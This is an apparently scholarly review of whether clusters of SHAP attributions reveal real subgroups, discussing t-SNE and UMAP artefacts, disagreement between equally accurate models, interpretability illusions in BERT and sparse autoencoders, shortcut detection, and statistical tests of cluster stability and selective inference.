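When analysts cluster a two-dimensional map of the SHAP values, the map can contain islands that the values themselves don't. To see how, consider t-SNE, which converts distances into probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between cases $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood around $i$, the probability that $i$ picks $j$ as a neighbour is

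$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE map. It multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. Suppose cases in the same group are 1 apart and cases in different groups are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. After we add 1,000 to each squared distance, the distances are about 31.6 and 31.8. Cases in different groups are now barely farther apart than cases in the same group, but t-SNE would still draw the groups as separate clusters. Real data can come close to this if every case also differs from all the others in some way of its own.

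*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) tested whether UMAP has similar problems. It compared a dataset of single-cell measurements with an impostor dataset, constructed so that all its points were nearly the same distance apart. UMAP's plots of the two datasets looked much alike, although the clusters changed position. In another test, UMAP produced very different plots depending on what small changes were made to 200 exactly equidistant points, which had no clusters.

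The researchers chose these changes deliberately, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. UMAP doesn't always produce false clusters, and it produced none from the raw features in Lin and Fukuyama's simulation. These plots can also hide real groups. In another test with 1,000 points from two groups, adding a single point could destroy the clusters in the t-SNE plot. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, but adding several could change its clusters considerably.

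UMAP involves chance, so running it again is an easy check. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) mapped a dataset of nerve-fibre tracts several times with the same default settings. Some members of one class appeared in the middle of another class in one map but not in a second. A cluster that moves or splits between runs is suspect, but even a stable one may be an artefact, since UMAP can draw clear clusters from almost equidistant points, as it did with the impostor dataset.

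Lin and Fukuyama recommend checking UMAP's clusters with principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the flat surface that preserves the most variation. They used it to plot the average SHAP values of each cluster. The plot shows how the clusters relate to each other, but not whether there are gaps between them, because averages leave out the spread among individual patients. Projecting the individual patients, or running the clustering algorithm directly on the SHAP values, would be a better check.

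None of the experiments on impostors and repeated runs used SHAP values, and there doesn't seem to be a direct test of how often UMAP creates false islands from attributions.

### Equally accurate models

The model in the threshold example returns 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A smooth model that uses $x$ as its score and answers "yes" if the score is positive makes exactly the same decisions. The SHAP values of the first model form two clusters, while those of the second form none. An analyst could not choose between the models by testing the accuracy of their yes-or-no answers.

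Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how much the SHAP values of different models disagree when their decisions match. The study used 24 datasets, four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression. It included only the test cases where all five models gave the same answer, on average 68.3% of the total. For each case, it compared two models' feature rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

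In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models' attributions, the correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models, and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In a sample of 200 people from the census data, the top three features differed in at least one place for 99.5%. The top features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. Clusters built from these two sets of attributions would probably describe quite different kinds of people.

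Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the main cause and that variation in training explains none of the gap. The evidence for the second claim is weak because it comes from XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their rankings matched perfectly, but this is expected because XGBoost with its default settings makes no random choices that a seed could change. Neural networks of the same type, which do depend on the seed, had a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons. The study also used different SHAP estimators for the trees and the logistic regression, which may account for some of the gap between them.

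*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared networks that differed only in the random parts of training. Changing the starting weights generally led to less overlap between their attribution maps than changing the order of the training data. Accepting only the most accurate networks barely improved the overlap, particularly on images, so stricter selection by accuracy is unlikely to make models' explanations agree.

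Unlike in these studies, Wang and colleagues knew which model's attributions were closer to the truth, because they had simulated the data. For each of their 81 datasets, they took the ten best models, all within 3 percentage points of each other in accuracy. The gap between a feature's best and worst rank averaged about 10% of the number of features. In an extreme case, a dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. The more the ten models agreed, the closer their rankings tended to be to the true one, but averaging the models' scores didn't remove the errors.

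All of these experiments compare features, not clusters. The most direct comparison of clusters is still Lin and Fukuyama's, in which the three models agreed on the simulated data but not on the Alzheimer's data. The agreement on the simulated data shows only that all three had learned the same rule. Agreement between models is evidence that a cluster reflects how the features relate to the outcome, but not that the population divides into separate kinds of people.

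### Regions of the model and groups in the population

The clusters in the threshold example correctly describe the model, which gives one answer for positive values and another for the rest. An analyst who had never seen this rule could learn it from the clusters. Each cluster marks a region of the model, which is a set of inputs that the model handles in a similar way but not necessarily a group in the population.

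For many purposes, finding a region is enough. Suppose a lender's model sharply raises the predicted risk for incomes below $30,000. Incomes have no gap at that point, so the people just below it aren't a natural group. But the cut-off determines whether they get a loan, so an auditor would want to know about it. A doctor who wants to give two groups of patients different drugs needs much more than a region in the model, because the drugs' effects depend on the patients themselves.

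Britton defends the search for regions because descriptions of a whole model leave out exceptions, while an explanation of one case may not apply to any other. In the bicycle data, the model predicted peaks at the morning and evening rush hours, but *VINE* found that it predicted a steadier rise at weekends. This region matches a real group of days, since people commute less at weekends.

To check that the clusters weren't arbitrary, Britton described each one with a single condition, such as "not a working day", and did the same for random clusters. The descriptions fitted the method's clusters far better than the random ones. This is good evidence that the method finds regions of the model, but it doesn't show that those regions are groups in the population. The threshold clusters would also pass this check, because "$x$ is positive" describes one of them exactly.

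Researchers often draw conclusions about the population from explanations of the model without noticing. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. They recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. This seems right for clusters too, and it allows that a region of the model may reflect something real.

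A threshold in a model can reflect a real one. If people become entitled to free medical care at 65, their outcomes may change abruptly at that age, although the population has no gap between 64 and 65. A model that learns this threshold has found a real difference between people on either side of it. But a model can also impose a cut-off on a gradual trend, and its predictions would jump in both cases. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to compare the recorded outcomes just below and just above 65.

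## Do people see patterns in extreme examples that are not there?

False clusters can have statistical causes, but people can also misread a cluster or a list of the highest-scoring cases when they look for what its members have in common. People can nearly always find something that ten examples share, and several experiments have tested how often this misleads them.

### One coordinate, three meanings

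BERT is a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. To find out what one of these numbers stands for, researchers often read the sentences that give it the highest values. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* with 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

In the Quora set, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were questions about what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who read only one of these lists would probably have felt sure of what the coordinate represented.

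To measure how common this is, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set was the top ten for a coordinate, the top ten for a random direction (a sum of all the coordinates with random weights), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random.

| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
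|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a coordinate | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Random directions produced patterns as often as BERT's own coordinates did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a coordinate stands for a particular concept. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% for coordinates and 66% to 91% for random directions, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between them. The interval for random sentences is much lower, at 6% to 31%.

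The 14% also understates how easily one person finds a pattern in random sentences, because it counts only the sets where both annotators found one. Individual annotators found a pattern about a third of the time. They varied widely, from 0.56 patterns per direction for one person to 1.6 for another.

### Why the top of a ranking looks meaningful

BERT gives similar sentences similar coordinates, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to each other at one edge of the data. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, which is why the sentences at that edge are questions about songs in one collection and dated events in another.

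A few outliers also appear in many rankings. One Quora question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. But these outliers don't explain the whole illusion, since it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

These rankings are of activations, not attributions. An activation is the value of a unit inside the network for one input, and it can be high even if the unit has no effect on the prediction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people misread attributions, but the same problem can arise with any score when someone looks only at the top-ranked examples. For example, the people with the highest SHAP values for blood protein may also share an illness or a hospital, and a reader could easily mistake that for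 what the model responds to.

Reading only the top ten sentences can also hide a real pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of the pairs of a coordinate and a word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups in all four collections. If the groups were in random order, this would happen for about one in 13 million pairs. Some coordinates therefore have a consistent relationship with certain words.

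### Sampling the whole range of activations

More recent work on language models often uses sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a few active units from a large learned set. Researchers call these units latents and hope each stands for a single concept. A language model usually describes each latent based on texts that activate it. Some researchers now choose these texts from the whole range of activations instead of only the highest.

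*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) described each latent from 40 texts, four from each of ten bands of activation, and tested the descriptions on texts from all ten bands. It compared sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. The descriptions of transcoder latents stayed more accurate on weakly activating texts, which a test using only the strongest activations would not have shown.

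*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests latents without using descriptions of them. It gives a language model four texts from the same tenth of a latent's range and one text that doesn't activate the latent, and asks which is the odd one out. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a similar test on latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and accuracy was significantly higher than that for 61 of 141 latents. Only about 7 such results would be expected by chance, so many of the latents do have a recognisable pattern, but the test couldn't detect one for more than half of them.

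A description can also fit the examples but fail on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new passages to match each description and checked whether they activated the latent. Eight latents had descriptions that scored above 0.9 on the usual test, yet none of the new passages activated them. Three of these failures may be due to how the new passages were written, because they began immediately with the relevant words. For the other five, the description was probably too broad, such as "music" for a latent that responds to only one song.

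Language models differ in how they interpret examples, much as the human annotators did. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model described the 100 most important latents of a small model, Pythia-1.4B, and another tested the descriptions. The score was 0.551, where 0.5 is chance, and it rose to 0.669 when the two models swapped roles. Letting the strongest direction of variation bypass the autoencoder raised these scores to 0.732 and 0.743.

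Even good scores need to be compared with those from a random control. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Planted shortcuts and false alarms

A person could recognise the source tag in the horse photographs because it was visible in the images and their relevance maps. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also help when the user doesn't know what to look for.

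The researchers trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or name a dog's breed. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class, as a shortcut for recognizing that class. To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class. For networks trained without a shortcut, the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

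Adebayo and colleagues computed four kinds of relevance map from gradients and compared them using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They used it for three measures:

- The detection score compares a reliant network's map of an image containing the shortcut with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. A high score is good.
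- The cause-for-concern score compares the maps of a reliant and a clean network for an image without the shortcut. A high score is bad, because the reliant network's map then gives no hint of a problem.
- The false-alarm score compares the two networks' maps for an image with the shortcut. A high score is bad, because the clean network then appears to use the shortcut. A variant compares the clean network's map with the ideal map.

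A false alarm here is a map that highlights a shortcut the network doesn't use. An engineer who trusted such a map might reject a sound model. Each cell in the table gives the tag's scores for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Map | Detection | False alarm, against the ideal map | False alarm, between networks | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 |
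| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |

The maps highlight the tag when a network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it. For dogs, the gradient maps of the clean networks were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of the reliant networks (0.71). Guided backpropagation had the best detection scores but the worst false-alarm scores on every task. Earlier work found that maps from this family of methods hardly depend on a network's upper layers, so guided backpropagation may just outline anything with sharp edges.

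The blurred background was much harder to detect, with detection scores from 0.13 to 0.35. (An appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that relevance maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. This may be right, but the cause-for-concern scores are poor evidence for it. The scores for the tag are between 0.32 and 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, which means the reliant and clean networks had quite different maps. However, an engineer usually has only one network, so can't make this comparison.

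The researchers also tested two other types of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when given examples of them, but was unreliable at detecting the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the relevance maps. When the user tested only ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, the scores did not reveal the shortcut.

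The measure for influence was the share of the most influential training images that belonged to the same class as the test image. This share rose when a network relied on a shortcut. An engineer could easily mistake the increase for a sign that the model was working well.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

In the same paper, 200 participants judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

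| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation brought the median rating of the reliant model below the neutral 3 when people had no warning, and only TCAV did when they were warned. This is good evidence that these explanations won't lead people to reject a model if they aren't looking for a shortcut.

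The study is weaker evidence that the explanations are useless. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning rated the clean model 4 and the reliant one 3, so the maps may have helped a little. But warned participants who saw only predictions rated the reliant model higher than the clean one, so a one-point difference may not mean much. The influential training images seem to have made unwarned participants more doubtful about both models.

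### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures were at fault, because they barely distinguish ideal relevance maps from pure noise. Noise scored 0.965 for detection and 0.996 for both cause for concern and false alarm, while ideal maps scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990.

The formula for SSIM suggests why. It compares two images window by window and averages the results:

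$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Two blank windows score 1, so two maps that are blank outside a tag covering 4% of the image score about 0.96 even if only one highlights the tag.

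For two windows of unrelated noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the SSIM formula gives about $C_2/(2\sigma^2 + C_2)$, which is close to 0 for strong noise and close to 1 for faint noise. This might explain why Adebayo and colleagues measured less than 0.001 for random images while Cardozo and colleagues measured more than 0.96 for random maps. A fixed rule of thumb for SSIM is unreliable unless the maps have the same scale and similar amounts of blank space.

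Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a reliant or a clean network. The score is the classifier's accuracy on networks it hasn't seen, and guessing would score 50%. For each shortcut, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes, then used 70 of each to train the classifier and the other 30 to test it. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image.

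| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | Solid shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance maps | 79.9%, 83.1%, 71.7% | 100%, 99.6%, 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7%, 88.1%, 79.5% | 67.5%, 86.7%, 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5%, 70.7%, 74.4% | 59.5%, 72.0%, 56.9% |

For the solid shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with relevance maps, even for images from other classes that had no shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that a person could use to identify the network that made them.

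This shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not that anyone could use that information to discover an unknown one. The classifier was trained on 140 labelled networks, and those that relied on a shortcut all relied on the same one as in the test. An analyst with one network and no suspicions has no such examples to learn from. The results are compatible with the user study, where people saw the explanations and mostly missed the problem.

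### Describing where a model fails

Engineers need a specific description of the cases a model gets wrong. Slice discovery methods look for sets of similar images, called slices, on which a model makes many errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could write correct descriptions from the slices these methods found.

The groups came from embeddings (the numbers a network uses to represent an image) and the model's errors, not from attributions. The experiment is still relevant because a person has to interpret a cluster of attributions in much the same way.

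Johnson and colleagues compared two methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, with a baseline of random images that the model had got wrong. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) had tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known slices. It found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model had to detect objects such as trains and giraffes in everyday photographs. Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 images and, for each group, wrote a description of where the model failed. This gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for images that matched each description and found enough to test 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

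| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant. PlaneSpot's groups were still as coherent as Domino's, and participants found them easier to describe than random errors. The matching images came from the same pool that the methods had searched, so participants may have already seen some of them, which would make the hypotheses look somewhat more accurate than they were.

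How well a description fitted its group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (a correlation of 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

A coherent group of images can mislead people. Suppose a model detects 70% of trains, both in snow and elsewhere. Among 100 photographs of trains in snow, it misses 30. If a slice discovery method collects 20 of those 30, every image in the group shows snow and every one is an error. Someone looking at the group could easily conclude that the model fails in snow, although snow makes no difference. Johnson and colleagues suspect that slice discovery methods do something like this, because they are designed to find images with high error rates.

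Participants also disagreed about what the groups showed. Three people described each group. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from this variety by discussing several possible descriptions instead of settling on the first.

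## How can a candidate subgroup be tested?

Suppose a model uses 20 routine measurements to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. An analyst takes the records of 4,000 patients that were not used to build the model, sets half aside and clusters the SHAP values of the other half. In one cluster of 120 patients, potassium adds a lot to the predicted risk, and most of these patients have weak kidneys. The analyst suspects that the model responds more strongly to potassium when the kidneys are weak. But these patients may simply have more potassium in their blood, or the cluster may be an artefact, and no single test can distinguish all three explanations.

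### Describing the group and finding it again

The analyst first needs a description that doesn't mention SHAP values, such as "kidney function below 30% of normal". Suppose 135 of the 2,000 patients fit it, including 108 of the 120 in the cluster. The description then covers 90% of the cluster, and 80% of the patients who fit it are in the cluster. The analyst can then examine the other 27 patients who fit it. If their potassium is normal, cluster membership also depends on the potassium reading, which makes unusual inputs a more likely explanation.

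With 20 measurements and many possible cut-offs, some description will fit almost any cluster fairly well. The analyst should fix the description and the cluster centres before looking at the other half of the data, then assign each new patient to the nearest centre. If the overlap between the patients who match the description and those in the cluster is about as high as before, the description wasn't a lucky fit. But the same model produces the new SHAP values, so any artefact of the model or the background sample will reappear, and the two clusters in the earlier threshold example would easily pass this test.

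Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, separated discovery from evaluation in this way. They trained a model to predict falls among patients at a German university hospital. They then clustered the SHAP values of 3,016 patients who had fallen and whom the model had flagged, which gave nine risk profiles. They applied the fixed cluster centres to 9,139 held-out patients with a predicted risk of at least 8%. The share who fell ranged from 12.5% to 45.0% across the profiles.

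Testing on held-out patients from the same hospital can't reveal a flaw that affects all of its records. Here, the data for patients who fell stopped at their first fall, while everyone else's ran to the end of the stay, so the profiles may partly reflect how much the staff had recorded about each patient. When Schulte-Althoff and colleagues used only the first 24 hours of each stay, the model's chance of ranking a random faller above a random non-faller dropped from about 95% to 80%.

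### Measuring cluster stability

A cluster may also depend on one particular training run. To check this, the analyst can retrain the model on resampled data, compute new SHAP values for the same patients and cluster them again. The Jaccard coefficient measures how well one cluster survives. For the original cluster $A$ and the new cluster $B$ that matches it best,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

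which is the number of patients in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them.

The adjusted Rand index compares two whole clusterings by counting pairs of patients. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first clustering, $Q$ the number in the second, $M$ the number that do so in both, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{M - PQ/N}{\tfrac12(P + Q) - PQ/N}$$

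The term $PQ/N$ is the value of $M$ we would expect by chance. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

Suppose the first run divides six patients into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The Jaccard coefficients are 2/3 for the first cluster and 3/4 for the second. Of the 15 pairs of patients, 6 share a cluster in the first run, 7 in the second and 4 in both. The chance term is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, so the adjusted Rand index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

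For a rare subgroup, the Jaccard coefficient is much more informative than the adjusted Rand index. Suppose one run groups 1,000 patients into clusters of 495, 495 and 10, and a second run splits the ten evenly between the two large clusters. The rare group has disappeared, and its Jaccard coefficient is 0.01, but the adjusted Rand index is still 0.98.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, studied 171 women in Hong Kong with migraine. Their model predicted the volume of white matter hyperintensities, which are bright patches on brain scans linked to damage in small blood vessels. K-means on the SHAP values gave three clusters, and the researchers checked them on 1,000 resamples:

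| Cluster | Women | Mean Jaccard coefficient | Jaccard coefficient of two random sets of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, few attacks | 16 | 0.64 | about 0.05 |
| Older, frequent attacks, higher blood pressure | 59 | 0.77 | about 0.21 |
| Younger, migraine raises the prediction | 96 | 0.58 | about 0.39 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the cluster sizes. The largest cluster looks the least secure, because any two sets of 96 women out of 171 overlap a good deal. The resampling also seems to have covered only the clustering, not the model's training. If so, the true stability is probably lower.

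Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, use repeated refits to form the clusters in the first place. They fit a separate linear model around each case, guided by the predictions of a more flexible "teacher" model, and cluster the coefficients instead of SHAP values. Clustering coefficients is closer to a search for differential treatment, since a coefficient measures how the prediction responds to a feature. They refit the linear models 100 times with added random noise, cluster each set of coefficients, and group the cases that usually end up together. Among 215 breast cancer patients, they found five subgroups whose models used different genes to predict the activity of the gene BRCA1. The gene FAM107A mattered mainly in one subgroup, although a single linear model for all patients gave it no weight.

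This method will return five clusters no matter how much the refits disagree, and Craig and colleagues don't report an adjusted Rand index or similar measure of agreement. The teacher also stays the same in every refit, so retraining it could change the subgroups.

A cluster can survive complete retraining without being a real group. Suppose a score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the population has no groups, and we run k-means with two clusters on two separate samples of 1,000 cases. It cuts both samples close to 0.5. The two cuts typically differ by about 0.01, so only about 1% of cases change sides and the adjusted Rand index is about 0.96.

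The fall-risk profiles may be similar. Their adjusted Rand index over resamples averaged 0.856, which is high, but their silhouette score was only 0.155, compared with 0.271 in the migraine study. The silhouette score compares each case's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one, so 0.155 means that the average patient was only about 16% closer to their own. Seven clusters were more stable than nine, but Schulte-Althoff and colleagues chose nine as a clinically useful level of detail. Their advice to treat neighbouring profiles as related, not as distinct clinical groups, seems right.

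Instability doesn't prove that a group is false. A real group of ten patients often disappears because a resample contains only six or seven of them. Deleting a few influential patients and retraining the model is a useful extra check.

### Comparing with simpler groupings

The adjusted Rand index can also measure how closely the SHAP clusters match simpler groupings, such as clusters of the raw measurements or ranges of the predicted score.

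Schulte-Althoff and colleagues compared their nine SHAP profiles with five ways of clustering the raw data. The gap between the highest and lowest fall rates was 32.5 percentage points for the SHAP profiles and 7 to 11 points for the other clusterings. The larger gap is not clear evidence for the profiles, because clusters of SHAP values tend to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones anyway, and the predicted score alone separates them better. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, roughly 430 of the 9,139 patients had a predicted risk of at least 50%, and about 81% of them fell, compared with 13% of the rest. Splitting patients at that threshold therefore gives a gap of about 68 points, which is larger than the gap across all nine profiles.

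Profiles with similar risk provide better evidence. In two of them, 13.8% and 13.6% of patients fell, and the predicted risks were also close. Rehabilitation and physical therapy contributed most to the predictions in one profile, while complex treatment, including cancer therapy, mattered more in the other. The risk score alone couldn't have separated these patients. The study didn't test whether the two groups need different help to avoid falling.

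This comparison is even more important for the subgroups from Craig and colleagues. Their method gives the most weight to training patients whose predicted outcome is close to that of the patient being explained. Two patients with the same prediction therefore get nearly the same linear model, and the five subgroups could be little more than five ranges of predicted BRCA1 activity.

In the migraine study, the obvious simpler grouping is by age, the feature with the largest average SHAP value. Yang and colleagues took the 87 women aged 38 to 60 and clustered their SHAP values again. The new clusters agreed closely with the original ones, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.92. This is decent evidence that the clusters don't just separate older women from younger ones, although that age band still spans 22 years. The check reuses the same SHAP values, so it doesn't test the model.

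They also clustered the women on raw age, attack frequency, attack duration and pain. The agreement with the SHAP clusters was 0.07, barely better than chance. So the SHAP clusters are different, but not necessarily better, since an arbitrary grouping would also score about 0. The model used six other features, including household income and blood pressure, and these may explain part of the disagreement.

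### Rerunning the analysis on data without groups

K-means returns clusters from any data, so the analyst needs to know what the whole procedure produces when there is nothing to find. One way to learn this is to shuffle the outcomes among the training patients, then retrain the model, recompute the SHAP values and cluster again. Shuffling breaks any link between measurements and outcomes. Suppose the silhouette score for the real outcomes is higher than the scores for all of 99 shuffles. If the outcomes were unrelated to the measurements, the chance of this would be only 1 in 100.

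This makes memorised noise an unlikely explanation. But shuffling destroys everything the model could learn, not just the subgroups, so a model that has learned only one common rule, such as a steady rise in risk with age, could also do better on the real data than on the shuffled data.

A more demanding test checks whether the cluster would appear even if the same rule applied to every patient. The analyst fits a model in which each measurement contributes separately, so potassium has the same effect whatever the state of the kidneys. The analyst then uses this model to generate artificial outcomes for the real patients and repeats the whole procedure on them. Weak kidneys tend to raise potassium, so a cluster of patients with weak kidneys and large potassium scores might appear again. If it often does, the original cluster is no evidence that the original model treats these patients differently,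 but if it rarely does, that model has probably learned something that a sum of separate effects can't reproduce.

### Testing for differences between clusters

Clusters formed from the SHAP values of certain features are almost guaranteed to differ greatly in those features. Statisticians call testing for such differences double dipping. Many studies report that their clusters differ significantly. Yang and colleagues, for example, found significant differences in age, attack frequency and blood pressure between three clusters they had formed from the SHAP values of these features.

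Suppose 100 readings come from a single bell curve, and k-means splits them into two clusters near the middle. The upper half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the lower half about 0.8 below. The standard deviation within each half is only about 0.6. An ordinary t-test gives

$$t = \frac{1.6}{0.6\sqrt{\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}}} \approx 13$$

where about 2 would count as significant, even though there are no groups.

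Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, correct for this by comparing the observed difference only with what chance would produce in datasets that give the same clusters:

$$p = \Pr\bigl(\text{difference} \ge \text{observed difference} \,\big|\, \text{the algorithm finds these clusters}\bigr)$$

They compute this probability assuming that the two clusters have the same true mean. To find the relevant datasets, they push the two clusters together or pull them apart and note the distances at which the algorithm still finds the same clusters. In one example, the centres were 4 apart and the algorithm found the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. If chance produced a distance of at least 4 in one dataset out of 10,000 and at least 2.8 in five out of 10,000, the ordinary p-value would be 0.0001, but the corrected one would be 1/5, or 0.2.

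They tested the correction on 2,000 simulated datasets with no groups. The corrected p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 5% threshold gives false findings 5% of the time, as it should. The ordinary test gave far too many small p-values. They also clustered two sets of 600 blood cells by gene activity, asking for three clusters each time:

| Cells | Ordinary p-values | Corrected p-values |
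|---|---|---|
| 600 of one type | All below $10^{-307}$ | 0.20, 0.27, 0.70 |
| 200 each of three types | All below $10^{-307}$ | All below $10^{-27}$ |

The ordinary test gives the same result whether or not the cell types exist, but the corrected test can miss real differences. In penguin data, the corrected test found no significant difference for three of the five pairs of clusters that contained different species.

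Gao and colleagues show that clustering one half of the data and testing the other half doesn't solve the problem either. To test the second half, we first have to assign its cases to clusters, and we do so using the same values that we then compare. In the bell-curve example, every new reading above the cut goes into the upper cluster, so the two clusters again differ by about 1.6 standard deviations.

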